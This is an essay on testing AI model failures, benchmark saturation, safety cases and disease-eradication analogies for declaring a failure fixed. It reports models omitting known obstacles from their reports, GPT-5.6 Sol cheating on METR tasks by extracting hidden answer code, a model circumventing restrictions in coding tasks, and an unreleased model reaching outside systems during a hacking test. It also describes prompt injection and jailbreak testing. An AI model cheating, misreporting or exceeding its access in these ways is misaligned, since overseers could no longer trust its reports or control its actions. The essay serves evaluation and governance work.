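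GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at telling users when its search tool had failed. In November, its successors did worse on a related behaviour. According to their system card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often left known obstacles, such as a missing file, out of their reports. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. Customers who use the models through other software may not get those instructions. OpenAI also found that the new models were less resistant to jailbreaks, and it changed which high-risk requests they refuse.

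Safeguards can weaken even without a new release. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of test requests that got harmful answers rose from about 6% to about 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from less than 1% to about 16% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Both models are old, and a developer can now run safety classifiers that a customer's training doesn't change. But a test of the original model doesn't show how a fine-tuned copy will behave.

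### How a benchmark can be solved while the failure remains

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Connectors, one of OpenAI's prompt injection tests, uses known attacks that arrive through services connected to the model. It became saturated within a few releases.

| Model | Connectors: attacks resisted | Harder test with search and other tools: attacks resisted |
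|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1% | 56.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 91.0% |

GPT-5.4 still failed on 30% of the harder test, although prompt injection looked practically solved when judged by Connectors alone. In September, OpenAI retired both tests as saturated and relied on a newer one, in which an AI system trained to attack models writes the injections. On that test, resistance to injections hidden in outside material rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so the failure rate fell about 18-fold. Connectors had stopped detecting this failure two models earlier.

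A developer can reasonably stop using a saturated test to measure progress, but should keep running it, because a drop to 95% on a test that earlier models passed almost perfectly means the new model has gotten worse at something. For example, OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, then looks for new ones.

A model can also score well on a test by remembering the answers, if the questions and answers end up in its training data. OpenAI now recommends against relying on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems, because it found flawed tests and evidence of such leaks. Similarly, a model could memorise the answers to a hallucination test with a few thousand questions about obscure people, and still make up birthdays for people who aren't in the test.

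A developer can also fit a model to a test without any leak, by keeping whatever changes improve the score. One defence is to test with material kept out of training. For half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used an attacking model that had played no part in producing the training data. If Astra had learned only to recognise the attacker it trained against, it should have done worse on that half.

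Sometimes a model passes a test by cheating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate, as quoted by Mowshowitz, is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the attempts with cheating gives 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Somebody therefore has to decide how to count cheating, and that choice can change the estimate by a factor of about 24.

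### Who makes the decision now

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the company's leaders the decision about the most serious risks. They accept or reject the safeguards that an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, and a committee of the board oversees the process. OpenAI can't deploy a model with dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks.

This kind of review can stop a launch. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release its GPT-6.1 Astra model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Cancelling a flagship model is better evidence that the review works than OpenAI's 2025 promise to let behavioural problems block a launch. But a statement that a model missed the bar doesn't specify what standard it had to meet.

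OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during an internal hacking test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, it described the results in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now reviews a model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Railways and nuclear plants have used them for decades. They suit AI failures because the developer has to explain why its test results support its conclusion, so a reviewer can challenge specific parts of that reasoning.

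A safety case is reliable only if people scrutinize it carefully. In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. In his official review (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors, and he blamed a widespread assumption among the people involved that the aircraft was safe anyway. AI developers face a similar temptation to assume a model is safe when it has passed most of its tests and the launch date is near.

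Outside testers can catch failures a developer has missed. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing whether the model would help someone evade screening meant to prevent biological misuse. With OpenAI's separate classifiers switched off, GPT-6 Astra had refused such requests, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. Variants with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers would still have blocked these requests if nobody had noticed the model's failure.

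SecureBio got access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the launch. It could report the problem, but OpenAI decided what to change and when to release. The updated variant's perfect score supports only a repair claim, because OpenAI knew which test the model had failed.

Governments have occasionally made this decision instead of the developer, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to customers the White House had approved. According to reporting that Mowshowitz relays, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick phoned OpenAI's chief executive to warn against a release without clearance, although an executive order had promised a voluntary process. Officials can act on evidence that a developer would rather play down, but in these cases they published no standard that a developer could test a model against in advance.

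### What the published rules count as acceptable

None of the company frameworks or laws discussed here sets a maximum rate for hallucination, jailbreaks or sycophancy. The closest equivalent for jailbreaks is the Minimal Standard from FAR.AI, an outside nonprofit.

OpenAI publishes many failure rates but not the rates it would reject. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted that the share of replies with forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. It called the absolute rate low and wrote that the model "meets our safety bar in this area". In a service with a billion replies a day, the increase would mean 200,000 more such replies daily. OpenAI also described the rate of serious misbehaviour in coding as low, but Mowshowitz read the system card's chart as showing that the model circumvented restrictions in about one in 400 tasks, and thought that was rather a lot. Such a disagreement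 cannot be settled without a limit set in advance.

The numbers that do appear in the rules describe harm. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. A jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon could meet that definition, but a wrong registration deadline wouldn't, nor would ordinary flattery, however many users received it.

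The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, sets stricter procedures. Developers that sign it must assess four kinds of systemic risk: hacking, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They must write down in advance what level of risk they will accept and justify it, and they generally need outside evaluators. They must update their report to the EU's AI Office when they have reason to think its conclusions no longer hold. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, with some exceptions. These rules come close to a duty to retest, but each developer still chooses its own level of acceptable risk. The code also covers hallucination and sycophancy mainly when they contribute to one of the four risks.

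Illinois will be the first US state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported them honestly. But the auditor can't find that a developer exceeded its limit on a failure if the developer's own rules don't set one. At OpenAI's recent pace of releases, a yearly audit would cover several flagship models, some of them already replaced.

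OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules and supports several California bills, including SB 1119, the bill on "excessively sycophantic" chatbots. It also supports SB 813, on independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. These two could make outside checks more consistent, but someone would still have to choose the limits.

### What public health means by "gone"

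Epidemiologists use different words for reducing a disease and for getting rid of it. Walter Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* (1998) gives the usual definitions, which fit model failures fairly well.

| Term | For a disease | For a model failure |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Cases fall to a locally acceptable level, and prevention continues | The failure is rarer than a stated limit in a stated use, and the safeguards stay on |
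| Elimination | There are no new cases in a defined area, and prevention continues | Thorough checking finds no failures in a stated use, and the safeguards stay on |
| Eradication | There are permanently no new cases anywhere, and prevention can stop | The failure can't happen, and people can stop checking for it |

"Controlled in this use" would be a duller announcement than "solved", but it would tell the customer to keep the safeguards on.

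Public health also has rules about when a disease may be called eradicated. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977. The World Health Organization (WHO) then had health workers search for further cases for two years, and offered $1,000 to anyone who reported one. An independent commission certified eradication in December 1979, and WHO's member states declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

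To be declared free of wild polio, a region must go at least three years without a case caused by the wild virus and show that it would have detected one. Other illnesses can also paralyse children, so health workers must find at least one case of sudden paralysis from a cause other than polio each year for every 100,000 children under 15. If they find fewer, they may be missing polio cases too.

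Nigeria shows why the second condition matters. WHO took the country off its list of polio-endemic countries in September 2015, after more than a year without a known case. In August 2016, health workers found new cases in the state of Borno, where armed conflict had kept them out of many areas. Genetic tests linked the virus to a strain last seen there in 2011, so it had been spreading unnoticed for about five years.

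Countries can also lose their elimination status. Canada eliminated measles in 1998 and lost the status in November 2025, after one strain had spread there for more than a year. The rule existed before the outbreak, so nobody had to negotiate over whether Canada should keep the status.

### What carries over to AI models

The distinct terms, independent commission and rule for losing a status used in disease eradication can also be used for AI failures. A developer can test its surveillance by planting known failures and counting how many its checks find, much as health workers test theirs by counting cases of paralysis not caused by polio. The reward for reporting smallpox resembles a bounty for jailbreaks, except that WHO wanted every confirmed case made public.

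A two-year waiting period would not work for AI models because new ones come out too often. OpenAI's last three flagship system cards came out about nine weeks apart on average. At that pace, about 11 successors would be released before one model could be certified.

Even if developers released models more slowly, two years without a case would mean less for an AI failure than they did for smallpox. Smallpox survived only by passing from person to person, so once every chain of infection had ended, nothing was left in the population to start a new one. A failure such as hallucination can return without spreading from an earlier case, because each new model can develop it during its own training, even if the previous model didn't have it. Attackers also keep looking for jailbreaks after a safeguard has held for months.

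For hallucination and sycophancy, a developer can check a set number of answers instead of waiting for a set period. A popular chatbot has enough conversations in a day for a random sample of 3,000, although checking them takes longer. Jailbreaks still require a waiting period because attackers need time to learn. Anthropic's 2025 public challenge would have ended with a clean result if it had lasted five days instead of seven.

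Customers can delay retesting by staying on a tested version if the developer still offers it, but they miss the newer model's improvements, including fixes for other failures.

### What a verdict would have to include

The developer of the voting assistant described earlier found no wrong dates in its answers to 3,000 questions about registration deadlines in Arizona. The developer has already specified the task, the users and the period. To call wrong deadlines "controlled", the developer should also name the exact version of the model and its instructions, because a change to either could bring the failure back.

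The evidence should include the number of trials and failures, the upper limit on the error rate that they support, and the share of planted errors that the grader caught. For a jailbreak safeguard, the evidence should also include how many people attacked it, for how long, what they knew about it, and how many harmless requests the safeguard blocked.

Someone who doesn't gain from the launch should choose the questions and check a sample of the grading. That person also needs the right to publish an unfavourable result. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows that an outside check can take less than three weeks, at least for a narrow question.

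The verdict should list what would make it lapse. Blockport reports that OpenAI must update its governance framework if a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk, and must review it at least once a year. Those triggers are sensible for catastrophic risks but too loose for everyday failures. For example, the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. For the voting assistant, the triggers should include any new model version or fine-tuning, any change to its instructions or data feed, and any change in Arizona's voting rules. A new kind of attack should also trigger a retest of safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

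A retest should repeat the cases that failed before and add a fresh sample. For hallucination, this is practical with every release. Testing with human attackers takes much longer. Participants spent about 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final classifier system, and repeating that for six releases a year would take more than 10,000 hours. Automated attacks can do some of this testing. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and planned to keep running automated attacks after release. Developers could reserve the most labor-intensive human testing for failures that could do the most harm.

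The developer also needs a rule, written before anything goes wrong, for withdrawing its claim that a failure is fixed. Suppose it claims that the assistant gives fewer than one wrong date in 1,000 answers, and people check 1,000 randomly chosen answers each week. If the error rate were exactly one in 1,000, they would find one error a week on average, and six or more in about one week in 1,700. The developer could therefore promise to withdraw the claim whenever a week's sample contains six or more errors. At that error rate, the chance of a false alarm over a year would be about 3%. If an update raised the error rate to 1%, the weekly check would detect the problem in the first week about 93% of the time.

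A withdrawal protects users only if they find out about it. OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of its GPT-6 Astra system card, and used it in September to correct health scores affected by a faulty test setup. The log works for researchers, but few voters read system cards. When the voting assistant's claim lapses, the assistant should stop giving dates and send people to the state's official page until it passes a new test.
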